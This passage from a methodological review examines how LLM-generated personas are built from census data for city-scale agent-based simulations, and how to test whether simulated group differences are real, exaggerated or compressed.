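In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found three common formats in the prompts of 47 earlier papers. Some prompts address the model in the second person ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some use the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and the rest imitate an interview in which the person has already stated her gender and race. The researchers tried all three on five open models, with profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender.

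Second-person and third-person prompts produced similar results. The interview format generally did best, with fewer stereotyped words and more varied self-descriptions. The largest effects were on which language the models answered in. When an English prompt directly instructed OLMo-2-32B to be a Hispanic woman, man or nonbinary person, 72% of its self-descriptions were not in English. The interview format reduced that share to zero, but for the smallest Llama model it raised the share from 8% to 13%.

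The interview format helped modestly on survey questions. For the best model, it cut the average distance from real answers from about 0.14 to 0.12, as long as the profile stated race and gender explicitly. Random answers would have scored 0.25. Two of the five models did worse than random, and changing the format will not fix that. Fröhling and colleagues found few consistent results across studies of format, so modellers should test a format on the model they plan to use.

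Another option is to use several formats across the population. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, wrote profiles in question-and-answer, second-person and first-person form, and gave each simulated respondent one of these at random, with the attributes in random order. This prevents one phrasing from biasing the whole population. But two agents with the same record may then act differently because their profiles are worded differently, so the population file should record which format each agent received.

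Public census records contain no names, so researchers have to add any name that appears in a profile. Lutz and colleagues used surnames with a title, such as "Ms. Garcia", to imply race and gender without stating them. This reduced stereotyping in the self-descriptions, but for the best model it didn't bring the survey answers any closer to real ones. Models also misread some names. Given "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a surname chosen because it is common among Black Americans, a model described a history enthusiast from Paris. A name can also suggest age, religion and class, and a researcher can't tell which of these the model has reacted to. If agents need names to talk to one another, it is safer to assign them from a list than to let the model choose. It is also safer to rerun part of the simulation with the names shuffled.

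A template can make real survey data misleading by exaggerating how strongly respondents feel. In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) simulated a social network of 500 agents whose profiles came from the American National Election Studies. The profiles used the words "You love" for any politician or group the respondent had rated above 90 out of 100, and included a matching list of people and groups the agent hated. Agents with the full profiles formed almost no ties across party lines, whereas about 20–33% of follows on the real Twitter crossed them.

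When Michailidis and Santos removed the lists of loves and hates and the party identity statement from the prompts, cross-party ties increased significantly. Removing the same statements only from the agents' public biographies made little difference. They conclude that the model, GPT-4o mini, treated the statements as instructions to follow. That is plausible, but the test removed information along with the strong wording. Replacing "You love scientists" with "You rated scientists 92 out of 100" would keep the information and test the effect of the wording alone.

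**Neighbourhoods.** A tract with a median household income of $41,000 could be described as "a deprived area", "an affordable area" or "a working-class community". All three fit the census data, but each suggests different residents. Lutz and colleagues tested only race and gender, so their results don't show which description does the least harm. A cautious choice is to give the figure with a comparison, such as the city's median, and leave out the adjective.

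### Rules for keeping sourced and invented attributes apart

The simplest safeguard is to store the origin of every attribute beside its value. For the man from Ohio, part of the file might look like this:

| Attribute | Value | Origin | In the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race | 58, male, White | Microdata record | Yes |
| Household income | $64,000 a year, in 2023 | Same record | Yes |
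| Religious attendance | Monthly | Survey respondent of similar age, sex and region | Yes |
| Hobby | Fishing | Invented by a model, with the model and prompt on file | Only in a comparison run |

1. Complete the record before any model writes, and don't let the model change it. *Animarium* follows this order, so that the LLM writes only one possible account of a person whom a statistical program has already generated.
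2. Take every attribute that the census covers from the census. A model should never choose an agent's race, income or marital status if microdata can supply it.
3. Translate codes with a fixed template that includes units and dates. "Not-in-family" should become "lives without relatives", and an income needs a year and an owner.
4. State what is unknown. *Animarium*'s records note, for example, that they don't include income or exact profession, because a profile without such limits leads a model to assert more than the data can support.
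5. Compare each finished biography with its record. A second program can extract age, race, job and family status from the text and reject any version that contradicts the file.
6. Keep the outcome out of the invented text. If the simulation is about vaccination, a biography that mentions trust in doctors has partly answered the question already.
7. Write the profiles at several levels of detail and fix them before running anything. *More Is Not More* (2026) did this for 20 characters at four levels, each containing everything in the level below. If a finding appears only at the levels with invented text, it depends on the invention.
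8. Publish the origins with the results. *Position* asks researchers to state where profile information comes from, whom it represents and what claims it can justify, and Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, offer a checklist for the purpose.

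## Getting decisions for a whole city from a few profiles

Once the profiles are written, the simulation needs a decision from every agent, often many times. A separate prompt for each agent is practical in a village of 25 characters but not in a city. *OpenCity* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that an agent simulated on its own took about 36 seconds, mostly spent waiting for replies from a remote server. At that speed, simulating New York's 8.4 million people one after another would take almost ten years.

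Sending many requests at once shortens the wait, but the researcher still pays for every reply. Large simulations therefore reuse answers across similar agents, or put several agents into one prompt.

| Method | When the model answers | What similar agents share |
|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | During the run | A probability of acting |
| Stored decisions | Before the run | A pool of answers |
| Grouped prompts | During the run | A description, but not the answer |

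### Archetypes

An archetype is one profile whose answers serve all agents with the same attributes. If a prompt mentions only sex and six age bands, there are 12 archetypes, whether the city has ten thousand residents or ten million. The program sends each archetype's prompt M times and estimates

p = number of "yes" answers / M.

Each agent then makes its own random draw, with probability p of acting. If p is 0.6, about 60% of the agents in that archetype will act.

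*On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (Chopra, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used archetypes to simulate COVID-19 in New York with AgentTorch, a program for very large agent-based models. The 8.4 million agents had attributes from the American Community Survey, and GPT-3.5 decided whether they would isolate at home and whether they would work. The prompt gave an agent's sex, age, area and monthly income, together with local case numbers, the months since the pandemic began and any stimulus payment. About 400 queries, or one for every 21,000 agents, supplied one weekly decision for every agent. The Chicago segregation model also uses archetypes.

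In their first test, Chopra and colleagues made three queries per archetype, so the estimated probability of a yes could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If 65% of GPT-3.5's answers would be yes in the long run, all three answers will still agree about 32% of the time, and every agent in that archetype will then act alike. GPT-3.5's results improved with more queries per archetype.

Repeated draws can also make each agent's behaviour too inconsistent. If p stays at 0.6 for four weeks and the program draws again each week, 13% of agents will isolate every week and 3% will never isolate. A real group with the same average might contain 60% who always isolate and 40% who never do. The weekly totals would be the same, but the people who never isolate would have many more chances to catch and spread the disease. A modeller can represent such a group by giving each agent a permanent random number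 between 0 and 1 and having the agent isolate whenever that number is below p. Real behaviour probably lies between these extremes, so it makes sense to try both.

### What AgentTorch's results show

Chopra and colleagues compared simulated willingness to work with official labour-force figures for December 2020 to March 2021. The match improved as they added information to the prompt, and the correlation over time was positive in three of the five boroughs. This is modest evidence, partly because GPT-3.5's training text may have covered the same months, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

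They then fitted three versions of the model to past data and used each to forecast infections and unemployment. The errors below are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| How agents decide | Agents | Unemployment error | Infection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Fixed rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| A separate prompt for each agent | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

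The researchers gave both LLM versions the same budget of 300 queries per step, so the version with individual prompts had only 300 agents, each standing for 28,000 New Yorkers. An epidemic among 300 people depends heavily on chance, so the bottom row doesn't show that individual prompts produce worse decisions. A fair test of reuse would run archetypes and individual prompts on the same small population.

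The fixed rules were also a weak baseline, because they applied the same infection and employment equations to everyone and included no separate decision to isolate or work. The comparison suggests that simulated behaviour should respond to events, but a written rule that made people more cautious as cases rose might have done as well as GPT-3.5.

### Stored decisions

If a researcher can list every situation in advance, the model can answer all the prompts before the simulation starts. During the run, the program looks up the stored answers instead of calling the model. Runs therefore take little compute and are repeatable, and random variation in the model's replies can't cause differences between two scenarios that use the same stored answers.

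Each new piece of context multiplies the number of prompts, though. Adding local case numbers, grouped into ten bands, would turn 96 profiles into 960 prompts. AgentTorch queries the LLM during the run because its prompts contain case numbers that the simulation produces.

Stored answers also don't cover situations that nobody anticipated. *LLM-powered reasoning in agent-based modeling* (Moon, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes older epidemic models because their fixed assumptions can't adapt to changes as they happen. Its alternative, HALE, combines an agent-based epidemic model with an LLM.

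### Grouped prompts

Neither kind of reuse suits agents with their own memories. Two nurses of the same age may have the same profile, but if one is at work and the other has just had lunch across town, they shouldn't get the same answer about where to go next.

OpenCity, Yan and colleagues' platform, groups similar agents and puts each group in a shared prompt. An LLM sorts an initial batch of perhaps 20 to 50 agents into groups and writes a description of each group. It then scores how similar each remaining agent is to these descriptions, and starts a new group for any agent that scores below 0.8 out of 1 on all of them. During the simulation, a prompt gives the group's description once, followed by each member's memories and location, and the model returns a separate decision for each member.

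In six cities with 10,000 agents each, grouping agents cut the number of requests by 74% on average and the amount of text processed by 45%. The simulations ran 635 times as fast, mostly because they sent requests in parallel. Cutting requests by 74% would by itself make a simulation about four times as fast if each request took the same time. Because providers charge by the amount of text, the cost fell by only about half, and simulating a city of millions remains expensive.

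In *Designing A Scalable LLM Agent Framework for Large-scale Urban Segregation Simulation*, a later version of the same work, Zeng, Yan and colleagues report how much grouping changes the decisions. They had 100 agents each choose a destination 100 times. The table shows how often an agent's favourite destination was the same as when it had its own prompt.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini, six cities | GPT-4o, two cities |
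|---|---|---|
| Individual prompts, repeated | 85–92% | 98–99% |
| Grouped prompts | 71–86% | 96–97% |
| Archetypes | 4–13% | 7–10% |

The 96% consistency reported in the paper's abstract is for GPT-4o. The main simulations used GPT-4o-mini, and with that model, grouping changed the favourite destination of 14% to 29% of agents.

Archetypes do very badly here because an agent's choice of destination depends on where it is. When a question depends only on the attributes in the profile, reusing an archetype's answer loses no information, because the individual prompts would have been identical.

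Grouping replaces each member's exact age, job and income with a description of the group, which can include traits that aren't in the data. One example describes young technology workers with high incomes who "prefer quiet recreational activities". No census records that preference, so the LLM invented it for everyone in the group.

### Spreading incomes evenly across a city

Yan and colleagues used OpenCity to ask how much of the separation between rich and poor comes from where people live, and how much from where they choose to go. They measured the mix of visitors to an area with the index

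S = ⅔ Σ |t − ¼|,

where t is the share of visitors from each quarter of the income distribution. An equal mix scores 0, and an area with visitors from only one quarter scores 1. If the four shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the score is about 0.27.

They first ran the simulation with the agents' homes placed according to census data, then ran it again with each income level spread evenly across the city. The average index fell from 0.845 to 0.172 in New York and from 0.665 to 0.232 in San Francisco. They concluded that residential differences were the main cause of segregation and that policies to mix incomes between neighbourhoods could reduce it.

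Zeng and colleagues state the same result more carefully, limiting it to the simulation and noting that it assumes people's preferences stay the same. In a real city, rents, shops and habits would change along with the neighbours. Part of the drop also doesn't depend on the LLM. If agents mostly visit places near home, giving every neighbourhood the same mix of incomes will make the mix of visitors' incomes more even across places.

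The starting point wasn't realistic enough to support a policy estimate either. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, the correlation between simulated and real segregation across areas was only 0.14 in New York and 0.23 in San Francisco. In the 2024 version, a simple rule-based model came closer to the real index than the LLM agents did in both cities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule-based model's typical error, converted from squared errors, was 0.48 in New York and 0.19 in San Francisco, compared with 0.59 and 0.39 for the LLM agents.

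### Who reports flu in Atlanta and San Francisco

Khaokaew and colleagues' flu simulation uses stored decisions, and it is simple enough to follow from the census tables to the finished map.

1. **Agents.** The program gives each downtown census tract a number of agents in proportion to its population, and draws their attributes from the tract's figures. Kong, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation to Control Data Bias*, describe an earlier version that drew each attribute separately. They warn that it could create a 16-year-old with a graduate degree and an income of $300,000, the usual problem with separate draws.
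2. **Profiles.** Two age groups, four race groups, two genders, three levels of education and two income bands make 96 combinations.
3. **Answers.** A prompt describes a new flu pandemic, the city and the person, and asks whether that person would get tested and report symptoms. The researchers sent each prompt at least five times to each of four small open models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, a Mistral model with about 8 billion parameters and Galactica 6.7B. They stored the answers under a five-digit key. For example, the entry "10121, 4, 1" means that the profile 10121 received four yeses and one no.
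4. **Infection.** Agents go to work, eat out and meet friends. An infectious agent has a 7% chance of infecting another agent at each contact. Agents who develop symptoms stay at home.
5. **Decision.** An agent with symptoms looks up its key and draws one stored answer at random. With four yeses and one no, it has an 80% chance of reporting.
6. **Official count.** An agent that reports has a 5% chance of testing positive and, failing that, a 50% chance of a clinical diagnosis. Either one adds it to the official cases.

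The average reporting rate was 65.4% in Atlanta and 64.7% in San Francisco. These figures apparently measure the decision in step 5, because the two chances in step 6 let only 52.5% of the agents who report into the official count. If each agent decides once per illness, the simulated authorities would record about 34% of symptomatic cases.

Khaokaew and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in the models' answers each attribute explained. The rates below are averages over five versions of the prompt, so they don't exactly match the results of the main simulation.

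| Groups compared | Variation explained | Rates in Atlanta | Rates in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above / below $70,000 | 19.7% | 82% / 56% | 87% / 65% |
| Bachelor's degree / high school or less | 16.8% | 80% / 54% | 86% / 61% |
| White / Asian / Black | 0.2% | 73% / 70% / 65% | 77% / 76% / 76% |

The choice of LLM explained another 4.4%, far more than race, age or gender. Dropping Galactica, a model trained on scientific text, changed the rates by an average of only 2.2 percentage points. All four models are now obsolete, so the exact rates matter less than how the simulation uses them.

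The maps showed less reporting in tracts with more non-white residents, even though race had almost no effect on the models' answers. This is probably because those tracts also differ in income and education, so treating the maps as evidence about the effect of race would be another case of the ecological fallacy.

### How accurate is a rate based on five answers?

When a program estimates a probability from n independent answers, the standard error is

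√(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.65 and n = 5, the standard error is 21 percentage points. Five answers can only give a rate of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. A profile whose long-run rate is 65% has a 24% chance of getting a stored rate of 40% or less, and a 12% chance of getting 100%.

The main simulation pooled the four models' answers, so each profile had at least 20 answers. This lowers the standard error to about 11 percentage points, if we assume the models share the same underlying rate. About 90 answers per profile would lower it to 5 points. With 96 profiles, that is about 8,700 short replies per city, which takes little compute with small models.

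Adding more agents doesn't reduce this error, because every agent with the same profile draws from the same stored answers. Rerunning the simulation doesn't reveal it either. To detect it, a researcher has to collect a second set of answers, run the simulation with those, and compare the results.

Averages over many profiles are much more reliable than the rate for a single profile. Each income band covers 48 profiles, and even one model's 240 answers for a band have a standard error of about 3 points, so the gap of more than 20 points between income bands is too large to be sampling error. Estimates are less reliable for a tract where half the residents share two or three profiles, because the errors in those few rates won't cancel out.

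### What the map adds to the census

When agents decide independently, Argyle and colleagues' formula also gives a tract's expected reporting rate, R: multiply each profile's share of the residents by its reporting rate, then add up the results. Suppose only income matters, and people with high incomes report 85% of the time and people with low incomes 60%. A tract where 80% of residents have high incomes will have a rate of

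0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%.

A tract where 20% have high incomes will have a rate of

0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 60% = 65%.

The calculation doesn't involve an epidemic, daily routines or contact between agents. With these two rates, each extra ten percentage points of high-income residents adds 2.5 points to the reporting rate, so the finished map has the same pattern as a map of the high-income share. Education and other attributes add more terms, but a map from the basic version of the flu simulation still mostly reflects how the models' decisions differ between groups. The remaining variation comes from chance and from differences in who falls ill.

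*Inferring Locations and Correcting Bias in Infectious Disease Data Using Human Mobility* (2026) does the same calculation with an explicit formula that the researchers chose, in which the chance of reporting rises with income. They average over 16 census income bands to get a rate for each area. They want data with a known bias, so it makes sense for them to set the bias themselves. Khaokaew and colleagues use an LLM to set it instead, so readers could easily mistake the LLM's assumption for a finding about the city.

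A researcher can separate the two by calculating R for each tract and subtracting it from the simulated rate. The difference could be a real effect of the simulation, such as households influencing one another, or noise. In a tract where only 40 agents fall ill, chance gives a standard error of about 7.5 points. The standard deviation across all Atlanta tracts was 7.6 points, so a few unusual tracts on the map may be due to chance.

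The sum also shows when errors in the synthetic population matter. If the effects of income and education simply add together, the tract's rate depends only on its totals for each attribute, so drawing the two separately does no harm. If combining a low income with little education has an extra effect, the synthetic population must contain the right number of people with both.

### How much the prompt matters

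Khaokaew and colleagues tried five versions of the prompt:

| Version | What it adds | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A plain question about reporting symptoms | Near 90% |
| 2 and 3 | A sentence about unequal healthcare and differing trust, and a request for a reason; version 3 also mentions testing and quarantine | Much lower in Atlanta, slightly lower in San Francisco |
| 4 | Facts about deaths, symptoms and transmission | 75–85% |
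| 5 | A relative's decision to report or not | 55–65% |

The highest and lowest of the five prompt versions differ by at least 25 points, about as much as the high- and low-income groups do. The income and education groups ranked in the same order in all five versions, so the direction of those differences is fairly stable, but the overall level depends heavily on the prompt. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026) describes an earlier tutorial in which the wording and order of prompts also changed a simulation's results.

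The researchers attribute the fall in versions 2 and 3 to the cost of quarantine, but only version 3 mentions quarantine, while both add the sentence about healthcare and trust. Changing one sentence at a time would show which one lowered the rate.

The same problem affects the household scenario. When a relative has reported symptoms, the agent switches to a second set of stored answers, from a prompt that mentions the relative. Average reporting fell slightly, from 65.4% to 64.0% in Atlanta and from 64.7% to 63.5% in San Francisco. The researchers suggest that hesitant households make some agents less likely to report. But by their own description, agents switch only when a relative has reported, so a hesitant relative can't influence anyone. The longer prompt probably produces fewer yes answers, as version 5 did.

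The description of the city matters too. Khaokaew and colleagues wrote three descriptions of each city and used the most detailed one for their main results. The Atlanta description mentions past unequal care and "mistrust of government communication". The San Francisco one says that contrasts in income and housing lead to unequal access to healthcare. The main result is that people with low incomes report less, but the prompt had already suggested a possible reason for this. The income gap may well remain without these hints, which could be tested by rerunning the profiles with only the city's name and comparing the gaps. For policy work, the researchers recommend simple, standardised prompts.

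### Is a wider spread an improvement?

An earlier version of the simulation used logistic regression (an equation that turns attributes into a probability) to determine who reported. Reporting rates ranged from 38% to 96% across groups with the regression, and from 4% to 100% with the LLMs. Khaokaew and colleagues present the wider range as an advantage because it includes groups that almost never report. Logistic regression does not assume that attributes such as income and education are unrelated, although they criticise it for doing so. It does ignore interactions between attributes unless the researcher adds some.

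A wider range is better only if real groups differ that much, and the study has no reporting rates for real groups. Some of the extra width is also noise. If all 96 profiles had the same long-run rate of 65%, about 11 of them would still get a stored rate of 100% from five answers each. Pooling four models reduces this noise, so noise alone can't explain a range of 4% to 100%, but it still widens the range.

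For the same overall rate, spreading the groups further apart also makes the people within them more alike. If 65% of a population reports, the variance of the yes and no answers is fixed at 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275. If the population consists of two equal groups with rates of 75% and 55%, about 96% of that variance lies within the groups, but with rates of 95% and 35%, only 60% does. In a group with a rate of 4%, nearly everyone refuses to report, which would be remarkable for a group defined only by age, race, gender, education and income.

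### Does agreement in direction validate the agents?

Khaokaew and colleagues first compared their results with the regression's. They ranked demographic groups by reporting rate under each method and found a correlation between the rankings of 0.416 in Atlanta and 0.411 in San Francisco, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They give the number of groups as 71, but the reported p-value of 0.013 fits about 35 groups per city. With 35 groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.65, or from very weak to fairly strong agreement.

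Kong and colleagues had no suitable data on who reports illness, so they adapted their regression from one fitted to a survey on mask wearing and assumed that people who wear masks also report positive tests. They replaced a person's sense of being vulnerable with being over 50, and dropped political leaning.

In that 2024 version, being white lowers the odds of reporting by about 71%. A woman under 50 with a low income has an 82% chance of reporting if she isn't white, and 57% if she is. The LLMs' average rates are instead highest for white people. The equation also has no term for education, although Khaokaew and colleagues count the order of the education groups as a point of agreement. They also cite a 2025 successor to the regression, which may have changed both features. A match with either version would show that the LLMs resemble another model.

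Their second comparison uses a real survey, the Understanding America Study, but it concerns the intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine:

| Change in attribute | Simulated flu reporting | Vaccine intention in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| From low to high income | 74% to 96% | 54% to 81% |
| From low to high education | 68% to 97% | 54% to 76% |

The directions agree, and the gaps are similar in size. But rates of 74% and 96% can't average to the 65% shown on the maps, whatever the size of each income group. These figures must come from a different set of answers, so they can't validate the answers used for the maps.

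The race comparison has a similar problem. According to the main text, Asian people come first, white people second and Black people third in both the simulation and the survey. In the appendix, which averages the five prompts, white people come first in both cities. The simulation and the survey also disagree on age and gender, which the researchers call expected because vaccination and reporting are different behaviours. That may be true, but it also makes the agreements on income and education weaker evidence, and if only the mismatches are discounted, no result could count against the simulation.

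Agreement in direction is also easy for an LLM to achieve. Researchers have written a great deal about the link between income and health behaviour, so a model could reproduce the direction from its training text without reliably reproducing the size. The map depends on the size. If the real reporting rates were 65% for high incomes and 60% for low incomes, the direction would be the same as in the earlier example, but the two tracts would report 64% and 61% instead of 80% and 65%. A health department that relied on the simulated map would plan for a 15-point gap when the real one was 3 points.

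A proper test would be to ask people who recently had flu symptoms whether they reported them, and compare the reporting rates for each income and education group with the stored answers. Khaokaew and colleagues list validation against detailed survey data as future work.

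## Testing whether differences between groups are real or stereotyped

In the flu simulation, agents with high incomes reported their symptoms much more often than agents with low incomes. This gap could reflect a stereotype about poor people or a real difference in the city, and we can't tell which without data on real reporting rates. If the real rates differ by the same amount, the gap is correct, and removing it would make the simulation less accurate.

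### What counts as a stereotyped difference

A simulated gap between groups is stereotyped if it is larger than the real gap, runs in the opposite direction, or doesn't exist in reality. Suppose a researcher has survey and simulated answers from homeowners and renters about a new development. In each set of answers, the gap is the share of owners who oppose the development minus the share of renters who do.

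| Real gap | Simulated gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 18 points | A real difference, reproduced |
| 20 points | 45 points | Stereotyped: exaggerated |
| 20 points | −15 points | Stereotyped: reversed |
| 0 points | 20 points | Stereotyped: invented |
| 20 points | 4 points | Compressed |

Compression does not fit the definition, but it can be just as harmful, because a city that relied on the last row would expect renters and owners to react alike. Compression also differs from flattening, in which members of one group are too similar to one another.

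The gap a survey finds between groups is itself an estimate. If a survey of 1,000 people includes 120 Black respondents and half of them support a policy, the standard error of that group's support is about 4.6 percentage points. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang and colleagues therefore count a difference as real only if it is at least five percentage points and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. When a survey finds no gap, researchers should also check that it had enough respondents to detect one before they call a simulated gap invented.

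### Splitting the variance

A simulation can match a survey's overall results exactly and still get the groups badly wrong. To see this, it helps to split the variance, a measure of how much people's answers differ, into a part between groups and a part within them. For a yes-or-no question,

p(1 − p) = Σ w_g (p_g − p)² + Σ w_g p_g(1 − p_g),

where p is the overall share of people who say yes, p_g is the share in group g, and w_g is that group's share of the population. The left side is the total variance. On the right, the first sum is the variance between groups and the second is the variance within them.

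Take two groups of equal size, with real support for a policy at 45% and 55%, and a simulation that gives 10% and 90%:

| | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Support in group A | 45% | 10% |
| Support in group B | 55% | 90% |
| Overall support | 50% | 50% |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance between groups | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| Variance within groups | 0.2475 | 0.09 |
| Share of variance between groups | 1% | 64% |

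The overall support and the total variance both match. On a yes-or-no question, the total variance depends only on the overall support, p, so checking the variance as well adds nothing. Only a comparison by group reveals the error.

The error reappears when the results are mapped. If group B makes up 80% of one census tract and 20% of another, real support is 53% in the first and 47% in the second. The simulation gives 74% and 26%, turning a 6-point difference into a 48-point one.

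Exaggerating the differences between groups also changes how agents interact. In reality, two people from the same group agree about the policy 50.5% of the time, and two people from different groups agree 49.5% of the time. In the simulation, those figures are 82% and 18%. If the agents prefer friends who share their views, the simulated town will split into two camps that don't exist in the real town.

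Chang and colleagues (2024) found a fault of this kind in an early study of generated networks, *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily*. They gave language models short demographic descriptions of people and had the models decide who would be friends. The networks resembled real ones in features such as density and clustering, but the models relied on political affiliation more than on any other attribute. As a result, political homophily, the tendency of people with similar politics to form ties, was well above the level in real networks. Those models are obsolete, but Michailidis and Santos later found a similar lack of ties across party lines among agents with survey-based profiles.

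### Evidence of exaggeration

A simple test compares the share of variance that lies between groups, called eta-squared (η²), in the simulated and real data. *When Synthetic Users Fail* defines a stereotyping index as the simulated share minus the real one. In the example above, the index is 0.64 − 0.01 = 0.63.

The study tested four models on the US General Social Survey and on World Values Survey data from 63 countries. The earlier result on gender roles comes from the same experiment, but its most striking case is confidence in banks. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real answers, but they explained up to 67% in the simulated answers.

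Attributes that a census records can produce the same error. Real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, but the gap was 74 points among respondents simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6. This model's typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap in the US survey and 2.5 times in the international survey. Its highest group also differed from the real one in 50% of US comparisons and 72% of international ones.

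Those typical figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers calculated real gaps from the full surveys but simulated gaps from only about 100 people per question, or about 14 in each political category. If seven groups of 14 people all had a true rate of 50%, the highest and lowest observed rates would still differ by about 35 points on average. Chance also raises η², to about 6% for seven groups that don't differ. The results for banks and education are much too large to be explained by sampling noise, but some of the smaller exaggerations may be due to it.

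Pew Research Center could run a similar test because it had real panelists and their answers. According to Wang and colleagues, it gave a model each panelist's demographic profile and earlier answers, then had the model complete new questionnaires as that person. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that these synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups and made some answers look nearly universal. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) adds that they were especially error-prone for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults.

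The exaggeration occurred even though the synthetic respondents were given real answers from the same person. This is important evidence for anyone using census profiles, which provide less information.

But a larger error for one group doesn't by itself show that a model has stereotyped it. Survey figures for small groups are noisier, which could account for some of the error for Black adults, though hardly for Republicans. People in some groups may also be harder to predict. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) compared LLMs' accuracy across groups with that of matrix factorization, a statistical method that fills in missing answers from patterns in other answers and uses no text. Both were more accurate for white, partisan and higher-status respondents, so biased training text can't fully explain the LLMs' uneven accuracy. A likely reason is that these respondents' opinions fit together more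 predictably.

That argument applies best to predictions about individuals. If a group's members are hard to predict but the errors go in both directions, the errors will largely cancel out in the group's average. An average that is consistently wrong needs another explanation. In simulations that use invented biographies, one possible explanation for Republicans is the leftward drift those biographies can cause.

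### Worse than giving every group the average

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) tested whether group labels improved a model's answers at all. It compared three leading models' answers with those in ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on seven topics including health, employment, crime and politics. Groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

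The survey's overall average would have been a more accurate estimate for each of these groups than the models' answers were. In the two-group example, a researcher who uses the average of 50% as the estimate for both groups is wrong by 5 points for each, while the simulation is wrong by 35.

A little algebra shows how a simulation can lose to such a crude method. Suppose two equal groups differ by g in reality and by s in the simulation, and the simulated overall average is correct. Each group's figure is then wrong by |s − g|/2, compared with g/2 for the average. The simulation does better only if

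0 < s < 2g.

A simulated gap is therefore more accurate than giving every group the overall average only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the real gap. If the real gap is 10 points, using the average misses it by 10, a simulated gap of 15 misses by 5, and a simulated gap of 25 misses by 15. By this standard, if a model typically makes gaps 2.3 times too large, using the average for every group would be more accurate.

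A simulation can also be less accurate than the average for a reason unrelated to stereotypes. If it gets a 10-point gap between two groups right but puts both groups 8 points too high, using the average for both is still more accurate. Errors this large are common. When Wang and colleagues tested eleven open models, the total variation distance between simulated and real answers for the whole sample ranged from 22 to 51 points, even though the models were given eight of each person's other answers. Subtracting the overall error from every group before comparing the gaps separates the two problems.

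Besides their overall error, the models in Ratto's results rarely reproduced which groups differed most. They exaggerated differences on some topics and understated them on others. They were less accurate for people with less education, low incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. A simulation of who needs a clinic or a benefit would therefore tend to be least reliable for the people it is meant to help.

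### Groups that come out too alike

*Necessary for What?* reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the studies that found exaggeration. Wang and colleagues used answers from 1,000 respondents to a Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 US respondents to an international survey on national identity. The models received eight of each person's earlier answers, with or without 15 demographic fields, and predicted the rest. For comparison, Wang and colleagues fitted a regression for each question to other respondents' answers, using the same information.

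The Pew survey contained 1,281 real differences between groups. The median open model showed a clear difference in the right direction for 22.6% of them without the demographic fields and 41.8% with them. Even with the fields, it missed 55%. About one in nine of the clear differences it produced was in the wrong direction. Its gaps between groups were typically about a fifth of their real size.

Two examples show how this would affect a study. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than white respondents to think the federal government should not make reducing inequality a priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within five points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to think that ensuring an adequate retirement income is not the federal government's job, but seven models reversed this difference.

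The type of question mattered a great deal:

| Real differences in the Pew survey | Reproduced by the median open model | Reproduced by the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances, such as savings and debts (474) | 76% | 92% |
| Attitudes, such as views on the government's role (807) | 22% | 77% |

The regression result shows that the models' poor performance wasn't due to a lack of information in the profiles. But the regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same question, and a researcher who already has those answers may not need an LLM.

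Wang and colleagues also shuffled the profiles, so that each person's earlier answers appeared beside someone else's demographics. Actual people with incomes of at least $100,000 are 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000–50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. After the shuffle, the gap between these two income groups in the median model's answers was 51 points when people were grouped by the income shown in the profile, but only 2 points when they were grouped by their real income. The model's answers depended largely on the income shown, and little on the person's earlier answers.

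In a simulation based only on census data, the models have no earlier answers to use, so they have to follow the label. The relevant runs are therefore those without earlier answers, in which the models reproduced 40% of real differences in the Pew survey and 34% in the other survey. The best models that Wang and colleagues tested reproduced about 60% of the Pew differences, compared with 82% for the regression.

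### How models can both exaggerate and compress

Ratto found both exaggerated and compressed group differences within one study, so differences between studies can't be the whole explanation. Models may exaggerate group differences where public debate strongly associates a group with an opinion, and compress them where the association is less familiar. That would fit the US result on political views and gender roles, but it doesn't explain the result on confidence in banks very well. Whether a question concerns circumstances or attitudes isn't a reliable guide to accuracy either. Wang and colleagues' models reproduced most differences in savings and debts, but on some questions Ratto's erased differences in access to services and other personal experiences. Income predicts savings fairly directly, while getting a doctor's appointment depends on much that a profile leaves out.

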